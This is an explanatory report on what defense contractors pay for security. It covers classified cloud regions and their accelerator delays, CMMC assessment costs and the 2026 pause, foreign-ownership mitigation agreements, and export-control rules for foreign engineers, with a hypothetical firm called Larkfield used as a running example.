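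Oracle is the only provider that makes a direct public claim about classified pricing. It says it charges the same in classified regions as in commercial ones, and that its competitors charge more for government regions and still more for classified ones. These claims come from a sales pitch that gives no competitor's prices. If both claims are true, the premium for classified regions depends on a provider's pricing strategy as well as on the cost of security.

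Cost analysts at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, forecast AWS prices and adjusted the forecast for the classified region their agency uses. Souiri (2019) withheld the adjusted version from *Forecasting Future Amazon Web Services Pricing* and showed the method on GovCloud instead.

There is no public figure for the percentage premium on Secret or Top Secret computing. The 4.2 percent premium for GovCloud should not be used as an estimate, because GovCloud does not need an air gap or staff with clearances.

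### Which accelerators are available

Classified regions have usually received new processors about a year or more after commercial customers did. AWS brought the H100 to its Secret region in August 2024 (AWS, 2024). In February 2025 it added the L4, a smaller accelerator that it described as suited to graphics and to running models (AWS, 2025). That July it added machines with a newer Intel processor for general computing (AWS, 2025).

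| Processor | First offered commercially by AWS | Secret region | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | July 2023 | August 2024 | About 13 months |
| Nvidia L4 | April 2024 | February 2025 | About 11 months |
| Intel Xeon, fourth generation (C7i) | September 2023 | July 2025 | About 22 months |

The ordinary Intel processor took longest, which suggests that a shortage of accelerators is not the main cause of the delays. AWS may have started with the hardware its classified customers wanted most.

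AWS does not appear to have announced the B200 or B300 for a Secret region by early October 2026, nearly 17 months after the B200's commercial launch, though it may have installed some without a public notice. The B200 reached GovCloud in May 2026, about a year after the commercial launch (AWS, 2026). The B300 reached GovCloud when only one commercial region had it, according to an AWS notice reposted in devamazonaws' *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026). Long delays are therefore not inevitable, at least for unclassified government regions.

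A delay in getting newer machines can cost more than a price premium. AWS says the B200 machine has up to twice the performance of its predecessor, which uses Nvidia's H200, and charges 1.8 times as much for it. A customer limited to the H200 would pay up to 11 percent more for the same work. The B300 machine costs 14 percent more than the B200 but performs up to 1.5 times as many calculations in FP4, a low-precision number format, so a customer limited to the B200 could pay up to 32 percent more for that kind of work. These are the seller's best-case performance figures, and real workloads will often gain less.

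The notices also don't list how many accelerators a region has. A Secret region with a few dozen H100 machines could run a trained model for government users but be too small to train a large one.

### Would the premium hold for a very large cluster?

Today's classified regions serve a small market. A Pentagon official said at a 2025 conference that the Defense Department had placed $2.7 billion in JWCC orders, with about 30 percent for classified work and 10 percent for Top Secret (MeriTalk 2025). Those two shares total roughly $1.1 billion, spread over several years and up to four providers. Each provider has to recover the fixed costs of its isolated regions from the share it wins.

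A company that built one huge cluster for its own use could spread those costs much further. If F is the fixed security cost per year, C is what the same computing would cost without the security, and v is the security cost that grows in proportion to the computing, then:

Premium = F/C + v

With invented values of $40 million for F and 3 percent for v, the premium falls quickly with size:

| Annual cost of computing | Premium |
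|---|---|
| $100 million | 43% |
| $1 billion | 7% |
| $10 billion | 3.4% |

There are other reasons to expect a lower premium. Accelerators make up much of a large cluster's cost, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to charge more for chips that will be used in a guarded facility. A cluster for one company also needs far fewer services than a public cloud region, which has to reproduce databases, marketplaces and support for many customers.

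Some costs, however, could grow faster than the cluster. Parts fail constantly at that scale, and a company that needed hundreds of cleared technicians in one place could push up local wages or wait months for clearances. A single user also has nobody to rent idle machines to. If use fell from 90 to 80 percent of capacity, each useful hour would cost 12.5 percent more. But a developer that trains models continuously might keep the cluster busier than a public cloud region.

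Disposal could be the largest difference. Under the JWCC contract, AWS needs approval to reuse classified equipment at another classification level or transfer it outside the Defense Department, and may have to destroy the equipment. Suppose a company bought $4 billion of accelerators and expected to resell them later for 15 percent of the price. If a similar rule prevented the resale, the company would lose $600 million, far more than the fixed costs in the example above. It would lose less if the rule covered only storage devices, or if the company kept using the old accelerators for its own secure work.

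The percentage premium for equipment and buildings would probably be lower in a very large cluster than in a small classified region, provided the owner could buy current chips and resell old ones. A lower premium is less likely for staff costs, since cleared technicians are scarce whatever the size of the building.

AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the government, Washington Technology reported, or up to about $38 billion per gigawatt. The plan covers GovCloud as well as the Secret and Top Secret regions, and AWS has not said how much of the capacity will be classified.

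## CMMC and the protection of unclassified defense information

Most defense contractors never use a classified computer, but many hold CUI. The Defense Department counts about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors, far more than the number of cleared facilities. It created CMMC to check how well they protect unclassified information on their own computers.

The department estimated that the program would cost about $4.0 billion a year, nearly three times what contractors spent on protecting classified information in 2017. Critics say the actual cost is far higher, because the department mostly counted the cost of assessing companies' security and left out what companies spend to put that security in place and maintain it.

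### Three levels and three kinds of assessment

The Department of Defense (2024) established the current version of CMMC in a rule that took effect on December 16, 2024. Level 1 protects federal contract information, nonpublic information that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Levels 2 and 3 protect CUI.

| Level | Security requirements | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
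| Level 1 | 15 basic requirements from the general purchasing rules | The company | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171 | The company | Every three years |
| Level 2, certification | The same 110 | An accredited outside assessor | Every three years |
| Level 3 | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The outside assessor, then the government | Every three years |

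The 15 requirements at Level 1 are ordinary precautions, such as letting only authorized users into a system and running protection against malicious software. The higher levels are based on two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. SP 800-171 covers a company's whole security practice, including how it monitors its systems and responds to a break-in. SP 800-172 adds defenses against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying different ways in.

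A company that meets all 110 requirements at Level 2 scores 110. A company that reaches 80 percent of that score can receive a conditional status if the rule allows it to meet the remaining requirements later. It then has 180 days to meet them before the status expires. At every level, a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

The government chooses between a self-assessment and an outside assessment for each contract according to the risk to the information, not the size of the company. Under the purchasing rule in Federal Register (2025), the contracting officer fills in the required level in the contract clause. A subcontractor that handles CUI for a prime contractor with a certification requirement needs its own certification, but one that receives only federal contract information can stay at Level 1.

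Larkfield would need Level 2 for its housing drawings but not for its classified computer, which is outside the program.

### The department's cost estimates

The department estimated costs separately for small companies and all others. This table puts its figures on a three-year basis:

| Assessment and affirmations over three years | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $17,931 | $12,126 |
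| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, certification | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3, government assessment only | $12,802 | $44,445 |

The estimated cost of Level 1 is higher for small companies because the department assumed that they hire an outside IT provider at $260.28 an hour, while larger companies use their own IT specialists at $97.49 an hour for the same work. For employees' hourly rates, the department added 30 percent to wages to cover benefits and some overhead, much less than in its travel-report estimate, where it doubled wages.

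A small company's Level 2 certification breaks down as follows:

| Work | Assumed hours and rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Director, 54 hours at $190.52; IT provider, 40 hours at $260.28 | $20,699 |
| Taking part in the assessment | Director, 64 hours; IT provider, 128 hours | $45,509 |
| Reporting the results | Director, 4 hours; IT provider, 8 hours; a few minutes of an IT specialist's time | $2,851 |
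| First yearly affirmation | Director, 4 hours; IT specialist, 8 hours at $86.24 | $1,459 |
| Outside assessors | Three people, 120 hours in total at $260.28 | $31,234 |
| Total | | $101,752 |

Two more affirmations at $1,459 each bring the three-year cost to $104,670, or about $35,000 a year. The assessors' fee is less than a third of the total. The IT provider's 176 hours cost more, at about $45,800. The director also spends more than three working weeks on the process.

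These figures are for a company that passes on its first attempt. If it had to repeat the second step and pay the assessors again, it would spend about $77,000 more. The Department of Defense also warned that its figures were estimates of average effort and that the market would set assessors' fees.

The tables contain at least one error. For small companies at Level 3, they list 48 hours of an IT specialist's time for $345, which would pay for only four hours.

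To get a yearly figure for the whole program, the department projected costs over 20 years and converted them into equal annual amounts at a 7 percent discount rate. The total of $4.0 billion a year corresponds to a present value of about $42 billion:

Present value = $4.0 billion × (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) / 0.07 ≈ $42 billion

The $4.0 billion annual cost averages about $18,000 for each of the 220,000 companies, but hardly any company would pay that amount. Most of the variation comes from Level 3, where a few companies face very large bills. The department expected 50 companies to reach Level 3 and 2,599 to get Level 2 certifications in the program's second year. It estimated that year's cost at about $276 million for Level 3 and $273 million for Level 2 certification.

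### The cost of meeting the requirements

The Level 1 and Level 2 estimates exclude the cost of installing or maintaining the security measures themselves, such as replacing an email system, buying monitoring software and hiring someone to run it.

The department does not count this work as a cost of CMMC because companies were already required to do it. The 15 basic requirements have applied since June 2016, and defense contracts gave companies until December 31, 2017, to put the NIST SP 800-171 requirements in place. On this view, a supplier that buys monitoring software in 2026 is meeting an obligation it accepted when it took the contract.

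The same rule gives good reason to doubt that companies had done the work. Some contractors responded to the 2017 deadline with open-ended plans, which the Department of Defense admits delayed full compliance for years. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required security. The department therefore cited widespread noncompliance to justify the program, but estimated its cost as if every company complied.

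That is defensible if the estimate is meant to measure only new legal duties. But the estimate understates what companies will spend, because a supplier that ignored the old rule and now faces an assessor must pay for both the assessment and the security.

The number of suppliers in that position is uncertain. Contractors have had to report their own scores to the department since late 2020, but few have had an outside check. By the time of the 2024 rule, the government's assessment center had examined 357 companies, less than 0.2 percent of the total. It chose them by priority and included the major prime contractors, so even a full set of their results would be weak evidence about small machine shops.

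The total depends heavily on how many small companies need extensive work to meet the requirements. If that work cost each of them $300,000, the omitted spending would exceed the department's entire estimate for certification once 34 percent of small companies needed it.

### Estimates from critics and surveys of contractors

The highest official cost estimates come from the Small Business Administration (SBA). When the Defense Department announced a pause in the program in July 2026, it cited SBA estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

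| Small company at Level 2 | Defense Department, 2024 (three years) | SBA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $37,196 | $388,600 | 10.4 |
| Certification | $104,670 | $593,800 | 5.7 |

The SBA probably included the cost of meeting the requirements, though MeriTalk reported only the totals. That cannot explain the whole difference between the agencies' estimates, because they also seem to disagree about the price of an outside assessment. A company has to meet the same 110 requirements whoever checks them, so the gap between the two rows should reflect only the extra cost of an outside assessment. The Defense Department put that extra cost at about $67,000, while the SBA's figures imply about $205,000.

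One company's quote falls in between. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person firm called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that preparing for Level 2, paying an assessor and making any necessary fixes would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is nearly twice the department's estimate and about $40,000 per employee, but it is a single quote from a witness who was asking for help with the cost.

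Before the rule was final, the SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses inside the government, warned of high compliance costs and said small firms could be the last to get assessors. Other commenters said companies had put off meeting the NIST requirements until they knew what CMMC would require. The department kept its estimates and replied that a company unable to meet the standard should not receive CUI, and that protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many.

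Much of the burden on small firms comes from requirements that do not shrink with company size. A five-person company needs the same access rules, activity logs and incident plan as a company of 500, but has far less revenue to pay for them.

Surveys give a more favorable picture of the program, but they are weak evidence. In a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC services, 78.2 percent were still working toward certification or already had it, and 75 percent saw value in Level 2 beyond winning contracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports the results without a sample size. Several of the percentages are consistent with 64 respondents (75 percent would be 48 of them, and 20.3 percent would be 13), but a larger sample is also possible. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are also more likely to care about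 certification.

The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said more than half favored pausing and reforming CMMC. Companies with complaints had the most reason to write in, so the responses do not measure opinion across the industry.

People also disagree about how much security the money buys. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, called independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors do what their contracts require. Davies said in September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows only how a company stood on one day. She added that CMMC did not explain how to protect a manufacturing line. Both can be right, since an audit can catch a company that never installed a required safeguard, but passing one doesn't protect a company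 from attacks the safeguards would not stop.

The 2024 estimate is a reasonable starting point for the cost of an assessment. For a small company that has neglected the NIST requirements, several hundred thousand dollars is a more realistic budget. Nobody has published an independent breakdown that would narrow the range.

### Why Level 3 looks so much more expensive

The extra requirements at Level 3 were new, so the department could not treat them as an old obligation. It counted the equipment, software and labor needed to meet them:

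| Engineering costs at Level 3 | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Total over three years | $4.17 million | $33.46 million |

A company seeking Level 3 certification must already hold a Level 2 certification, which adds the cost of the Level 2 assessment. The government does not charge for the Level 3 assessment, and a small company's own work on it costs $12,802 over three years.

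The department counted both the cost of meeting the requirements and the cost of assessment at only one level. At that level, a small company spends more than 300 times as much on meeting the requirements as on showing that it has met them. The ratio would not apply to Level 2, whose requirements are easier and often overlap with what a careful business already does, but it shows how much of the total cost an estimate can miss when it covers only assessments.

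The tables therefore exaggerate the difference in cost between Level 2 and Level 3. A company with no security program could spend heavily to reach Level 2 without any of that spending appearing in the department's figures.

### Cloud services and CUI enclaves

A contractor that stores CUI with an outside cloud provider must use one that meets the FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent. FedRAMP is the federal program for approving cloud services. The ordinary version of a company's email or file-storage service may not qualify. If it doesn't, the company has to buy a government version or move to another provider.

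The premium varies by product, and the published premiums for Salesforce and Amazon's GovCloud are poor guides to the price of office software, which is priced per user. Assuming the government version costs an extra $30 per user per month, Larkfield would pay $28,800 more a year to cover all eighty employees but only $4,320 more to cover twelve.

A company can limit the number of users by building an enclave, a separate part of its network that holds all its CUI. The NIST requirements apply only to equipment that stores, processes or transmits CUI or that protects such equipment. If twelve Larkfield employees use the housing drawings, the company could give them separate accounts and laptops and leave everyone else on the ordinary office network.

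Suppose the security has a fixed cost of $60,000 a year and each protected user adds $3,000. Both figures are invented:

| | Users | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 80 | $300,000 |
| Enclave | 12 | $96,000 |

The enclave saves $204,000, or 68 percent, but lost time can offset part of that. If each of the twelve engineers spends 15 minutes a day moving between the two systems, Larkfield loses 720 hours over 240 working days, which costs $90,000 at $125 an hour.

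Enclaves work less well in manufacturing because drawings have to reach the shop floor. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the precision manufacturer Win-Tech, told the House subcommittee that engineering drawings cannot be redacted without losing details a supplier needs. A heat-treatment shop may need the full drawing for a single step, in which case it also needs Level 2. Some suppliers might turn down the work.

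The SBA's Office of Advocacy asked the department for guidance on setting up enclaves. The department declined, saying each company's systems are different, and predicted that outside IT providers would offer affordable enclaves. PreVeil, one vendor in this market, says more than 3,000 small and medium defense contractors use its encrypted email and file storage.

The department also rejected a proposal to let suppliers handle CUI only on government-hosted platforms. Two witnesses at the November hearing proposed a similar secure online space where suppliers could work with CUI without storing it themselves. Giddens agreed that this could help but said machinists would still need some drawings on paper.

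Clearer marking could save more than any of these arrangements. If a customer marks a whole data package as CUI when only a few pages qualify, the supplier has to protect every system that handles it. Lattie said the department's review found that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

### Liability for false statements

A contractor that skips required security saves money but risks being sued under the False Claims Act if someone finds out. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A contractor that bills for its work while knowing it has broken the contract's cybersecurity terms can be liable even if its systems are never hacked.

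On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports the government's allegations that the companies lacked required security plans for long periods between January 2018 and October 2024, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored defense information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met the FedRAMP standard. The government did not identify a specific breach.

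Spread over that period, the settlement comes to about $1.9 million a year, several times the SBA's estimate of the one-time cost of certifying a small company. The two ILC companies, though, may be much larger than the firms the SBA had in mind. The settlement resolved the allegations without establishing that they were true.

CMMC adds to this exposure by requiring a company official to affirm compliance every year. An outside assessment gives some protection, since the assessor may find a gap before the company affirms that none exists. A self-assessment costs less but relies on the company's own judgment, and a small firm may have no one qualified to make it.

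### The rollout after November 10, 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, defined by start date rather than by the program's three levels. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 was due on November 10, 2026, and would have brought in outside certification for many contracts. Level 3 requirements were to follow in 2027 and full use of the program in 2028.

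On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 before it began, along with the later phases, and started a 60-day review, blaming what MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* called "prohibitive compliance costs." A September 3 memo then told contracting officers to remove outside-assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. During the suspension, program managers may ask only for self-assessments, not outside certification or a Level 3 government assessment, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*.

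The review had ended by the time of the House hearing on November 18, but the suspension was still in effect. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and whose position depends on the program continuing, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations but defends the use of private assessors.

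Phase 2 might have run short of assessors even without the suspension. In May 2026, experts said the program had roughly 100 assessors but needed thousands (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*).

The department's assumptions allow a rough check. It assumes that each certification takes 120 assessor hours at a small company and 200 at a larger one. The rule's opening summary gives a forecast of only 135 certifications in the first year and 673 in the second, but these match the cost tables' numbers for larger companies alone. Adding small companies raises the totals to 517 and 2,599. The fourth-year figure below assumes the second year's mix of small and larger companies and 1,800 working hours per assessor.

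| Year of the program | Certifications | Assessor hours | Full-time assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 517 | 72,840 | 40 |
| Second | 2,599 | 365,720 | 203 |
| Fourth | About 17,200 | About 2.4 million | About 1,340 |

If the 100 are individual people, they could have handled the first year's assessments but only half of the second year's. If they are companies with several assessors each, the shortage would have come later. These hours would not require "thousands" of assessors by the fourth year, but assessors also travel, train and wait between jobs. Scarcity would also have raised prices. Doubling the assessors' rate would add $31,234, or about 31 percent, to the cost of a small company's certification.

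The suspension saves a small company at most about $67,000 over three years, the difference between the department's cost estimates for an outside assessment and a self-assessment. The company must still meet all 110 requirements under any contract that includes the defense clause. The government can still conduct some assessments itself, and Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* notes that the False Claims Act still applies.

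Some suppliers will save even less, because their customers can require certification even if the government does not. In Redspin's survey, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements, and 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their primes about the suspension. Among prime contractors, 23.3 percent were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their suppliers and 39.5 percent had not decided.

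## Limiting foreign owners' control of a cleared company

Secure rooms and protected networks do little good if a foreign owner can order a company's managers to hand over information, or replace the ones who refuse. The government therefore limits a foreign owner's control before it lets the company do classified work. The company pays for those limits on top of its other security costs.

Most cleared companies avoid this expense. DCSA reported that more than 600 facilities operated under some form of FOCI mitigation, according to Holland & Knight (2022). That is about 5 percent of the cleared facilities it oversees.

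### How DCSA decides

A company that reports a foreign tie on Form SF 328 may still qualify for a clearance. DCSA judges whether the tie amounts to FOCI, how much risk it creates and what would reduce that risk. A company that already has a clearance must update the form after any significant change. It must also notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and propose a way to limit the buyer's control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, may review the sale on a different timetable.

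DCSA weighs several factors together under the Code of Federal Regulations. It considers any record of espionage against US targets and any security agreements between the United States and the owner's country. It looks at whether the company has obeyed US law, whether it has ever transferred technology without permission, and how sensitive the information in its contract is. It also traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and checks whether a foreign government holds a stake.

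The regulation sets no percentage at which a minority investment becomes control. An investor with 20 percent of the shares and the right to appoint directors may have more power than one with 40 percent and no such right. DCSA has paid less attention to the size of the stake since 2015, according to *FOCI Update*, a 2023 client alert from White & Case, a law firm that handles these cases. The firm says DCSA also wants to know about foreign suppliers, investors who may observe board meetings, and the partners behind venture capital funds.

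A company with no foreign shareholders can still come under FOCI, for example if it owes a large debt to a foreign bank or earns most of its income from one foreign customer. It may then have to refinance the loan, find other customers or separate the unit that does classified work.

### The remedies, from lightest to heaviest

If a German camera maker buys 10 percent of Larkfield and gets no say in choosing the board, a **board resolution** may be enough, and the investor gives up almost nothing. Larkfield's directors would identify the shareholder and its shares, and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information and can be kept from getting it. They would confirm this every year.

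DCSA can use a special board resolution to add conditions, such as monitoring electronic communications or telling government customers about foreign suppliers. White & Case found that these resolutions had become more common by 2023.

If the German company instead buys 30 percent and gets a board seat, Larkfield may need a **security control agreement**. The investor keeps its seat, but at least one outside director must join the board. Outside directors are cleared US citizens who live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The agreement does not restrict which classified information Larkfield may see.

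A buyer that takes over the whole company faces stricter limits. Under a **special security agreement**, the owner keeps some board seats and a direct say in running the business. Outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives (Kitzman, 2023, *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*), so an owner that wants three seats needs at least four outside directors. The company may also need extra approval to see the most sensitive information.

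A **proxy agreement** removes that restriction but takes away most of the owner's power. The owner transfers its voting rights to cleared US citizens, called proxy holders, who sit on the board and act independently. The owner has no representatives on the board but keeps the financial benefit of its shares. The agreement may also let it approve or block a few major decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. The company must be able to operate as a business without the owner's help.

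Under a **voting trust**, the owner also gives trustees legal title to its shares. The trustees have much the same powers as proxy holders, and the company again faces no special limits on access to classified information.

A foreign buyer must therefore choose between keeping a say in how the company is run and having easier access to sensitive contracts. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014) gives figures for 2011 that are consistent with this. Of 16 contractors with special security agreements, 12 needed access only to Secret information, while all nine with proxy agreements needed Top Secret. No contractor had a voting trust. The numbers are small, and they do not show whether the owners chose proxy agreements or the government insisted on them.

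In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited clearance for a single contract without any of these remedies. The contracting agency must say that the company's access is essential, and the United States normally needs an industrial security agreement with the owner's country.

### What an agreement costs

Any arrangement stricter than a board resolution requires a government security committee, made up of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with any cleared company officers on the board. The committee oversees the protection of classified information, and its chair must approve management's choice of FSO. The company may also have to write several plans and get DCSA's approval for them.

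| Requirement | What the company pays for |
|---|---|
| Outside directors, proxy holders or trustees | Fees, travel and time for meetings |
| Government security committee | Staff work, records and investigations of violations |
| Electronic communications plan | Separate email servers, firewalls and monitoring |
| Affiliated operations plan | Controls on services shared with the owner, or replacements for them |
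| Facilities location plan | Premises away from the owner's offices |
| Technology control plan | Badges, escorts and separate work areas for non-citizens |
| Annual review | A detailed compliance report and a meeting with DCSA |

According to the 2014 rule, companies averaged two outside directors under a security control agreement, three outside directors under a special security agreement, and three proxy holders under a proxy agreement. The government pays for these directors' and proxy holders' background investigations. The Department of Defense estimated the cost for 2011 at $181,791 for 85 people, or about $2,100 each.

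The company pays the directors for their time. The board and security committee meet quarterly, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, and the agency also provides a six-part training course. If three directors each received more than about $44,500 a year, their combined fees would exceed the $133,612 that the average small business with classified storage spent on all its security in 2017.

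These fees depend more on the number of directors than on the size of the company. At an assumed $60,000 each, three directors would cost $180,000 a year. That is $2,250 per employee at Larkfield, but only $22.50 at a company with 8,000 employees.

A poorly chosen outside director can be hard to remove. Brower and Capito, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (2025) that an outside director whom the company tries to remove may complain to the government about improper foreign control.

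Keeping the company separate from its owner can cost more than the directors do. Buyers often expect to save money by combining payroll, accounting and computer systems. If the German owner could run these systems for $200,000 a year less than Larkfield pays now, but DCSA refused to allow it, Larkfield would miss that saving every year, and the loss would not appear in its security budget. The regulation does not ban all shared services, so an approved affiliated operations plan could preserve some of the saving.

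The amount of legal work depends partly on how long the negotiations last. White & Case said in 2023 that cases involving FOCI generally took more than a year, while ISI estimated 120 to 180 days or more for facility clearances in general. Both are practitioners' estimates, and a law firm may see harder cases than average. White & Case described five stages of review within DCSA and said delays occurred when a company omitted information, asked for changes to the standard agreement or had to revise its plans several times.

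The wait hurts new contractors most, because a company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as classified information is not at risk.

### National interest determinations

Companies with special security agreements may need a national interest determination before they can see proscribed information. The determination is a finding that the company's access is consistent with US national security interests. Proscribed information covers Top Secret material, sensitive compartmented information, special access programs, communications security information and Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and materials.

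DCSA had up to 30 days to assess a request. If another agency controlled the information, that agency had 30 more days. Together, the two periods account for the wait of at least 60 days that the Defense Department counted. The Director of National Intelligence decides on SCI, the Energy Department on Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency on communications security.

Congress ended this requirement for certain allied-owned companies starting October 1, 2020. To qualify, a company must have a special security agreement, and all its parent companies must be in countries that belong to the national technology and industrial base, a legal grouping of the United States and close allies. When the department wrote its rule, those allies were Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. A German-owned Larkfield would still need a determination for its SCI contract.

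The notice that added the NISPOM to the Code of Federal Regulations gives an estimated saving of $11.81 million a year for twenty companies. This estimate counts nearly the whole 60-day wait as lost working time. If the employees had worked at half their normal productivity during the wait, the saving would be about $5.9 million a year.

The estimate also assumes that each company faces a new wait every year. But a company with an approval for SCI, Restricted Data or communications security often does not need a new approval when it renews a contract or wins a similar contract. The twenty companies had also held waivers since summer 2019 for information under the Defense Secretary's control, so some of the delay had already ended. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any waits longer than the 60-day minimum.

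### Ownership review for unclassified contracts

A foreign-owned company has usually been able to avoid FOCI mitigation by staying out of classified work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 extends ownership review to Defense Department contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, including unclassified ones. On May 7, 2026, the department proposed a rule to put this requirement into its contracts (Federal Register, 2026). Comments closed on July 6. As of mid-July, the department had not made the rule final, and the contract clauses will not bind companies unless it does.

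Under the proposal, bidders would submit Form SF 328 and contact details for any foreign beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately benefit from the ownership). A contracting officer could not award or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's records listed the company as eligible. If the government found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a remedy at award and put it in place within 90 days. That is much faster than the year or more White & Case described, although remedies for unclassified work may be simpler.

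Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a particular contract posed a national security risk. The department had not yet chosen the official.

The Defense Department argues that foreign adversaries have used ownership ties to reach sensitive unclassified information and technology. Pillsbury, a law firm, says that companies without clearances may have to mitigate foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) to win most defense contracts, and that the FOCI review could eliminate competitors before a contract is awarded.

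The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. It started with 3,774 companies that win contracts above $5 million, then assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder. The total includes the subcontractors but not the 7,548 bidders. Even so, the estimate may be too high, because the rule would apply only to subcontracts above $5 million and many are smaller.

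The paperwork estimates in the Federal Register notice add up to about $8.2 million, including $168,534 a year for bidders to check that their disclosures are current, but they exclude the cost of mitigation. If 5 percent of the 37,740 companies needed mitigation, the same share as among cleared facilities, and each spent an assumed $100,000 a year on it, the cost would be about $189 million, or about 23 times the paperwork estimate. The true share could be higher, since some companies with foreign owners may have stayed out of classified work to avoid mitigation agreements.

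Limited capacity at DCSA could also cause delays. The agency handles about 2,000 FOCI cases a year and expects about 41,000 once Section 847 is fully in effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. GAO found that DCSA added 42 people at headquarters in fiscal 2025, partly to prepare for the wider duty to vet companies. Its industrial security staff grew by 19 percent that year, far less than the expected twentyfold rise in cases. Many of the new cases may need only a quick check of the form, but companies with complicated ownership could wait longer for a decision. Under the proposal, they could not receive a covered contract until they had one.

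## Export controls and foreign-national staff

Export law limits what a company can show the engineers it employs from abroad, even if all its owners are American. The cost of complying depends mainly on which rules cover the information and which citizenships each engineer has held.

### Two regimes and two tests of nationality

Larkfield's camera falls under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), while its cooling unit falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The EAR do not cover anything that only the State Department controls, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

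The EAR restrict the release of "technology," meaning information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also restricts the release of source code, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* explains that a foreign technician can usually operate a controlled machine without a license but may need one to learn how to build it. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, the ITAR don't use the term "deemed export" in the same way but regulate the release of technical data to foreign persons similarly.

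The regimes differ more on nationality. The EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR treat it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If Larkfield's German engineer used to be a Chinese citizen, the EAR still count her as German. Under the ITAR, showing her the camera's housing drawings is an export to both Germany and China, and the State Department's policy is to deny arms exports to China.

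### A deemed-export decision, step by step

If Larkfield wants the German engineer to redesign the cooling unit, it first has to classify the technology by finding its code on the Commerce Control List. Companies can do this themselves or ask the government for an official answer, which took an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. If Larkfield isn't sure which regime applies, it can ask the State Department to decide.

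Next, Larkfield determines whether she is a US person. If she is, for instance because she has a green card, she needs no license. Otherwise, Larkfield applies the EAR's nationality test. If she grew up in Germany and then became a permanent resident of Canada, the relevant country is Canada.

Larkfield then checks whether it would need a license to send the same technology to that country. If not, she can start work. If so, a license exception may still apply. One exception, TSR, requires a written assurance before the company releases the technology.

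If no exception applies, Larkfield applies for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person. Each application needs the person's passport, visa and work authorization, a letter describing the technology and her exact duties, and a resume that explains any gaps in work or education. Describing the purpose as "for research purposes" is not enough. The resume must also list all her foreign citizenships and permanent residencies, so a second nationality can affect the review even if it doesn't determine whether she needs a license.

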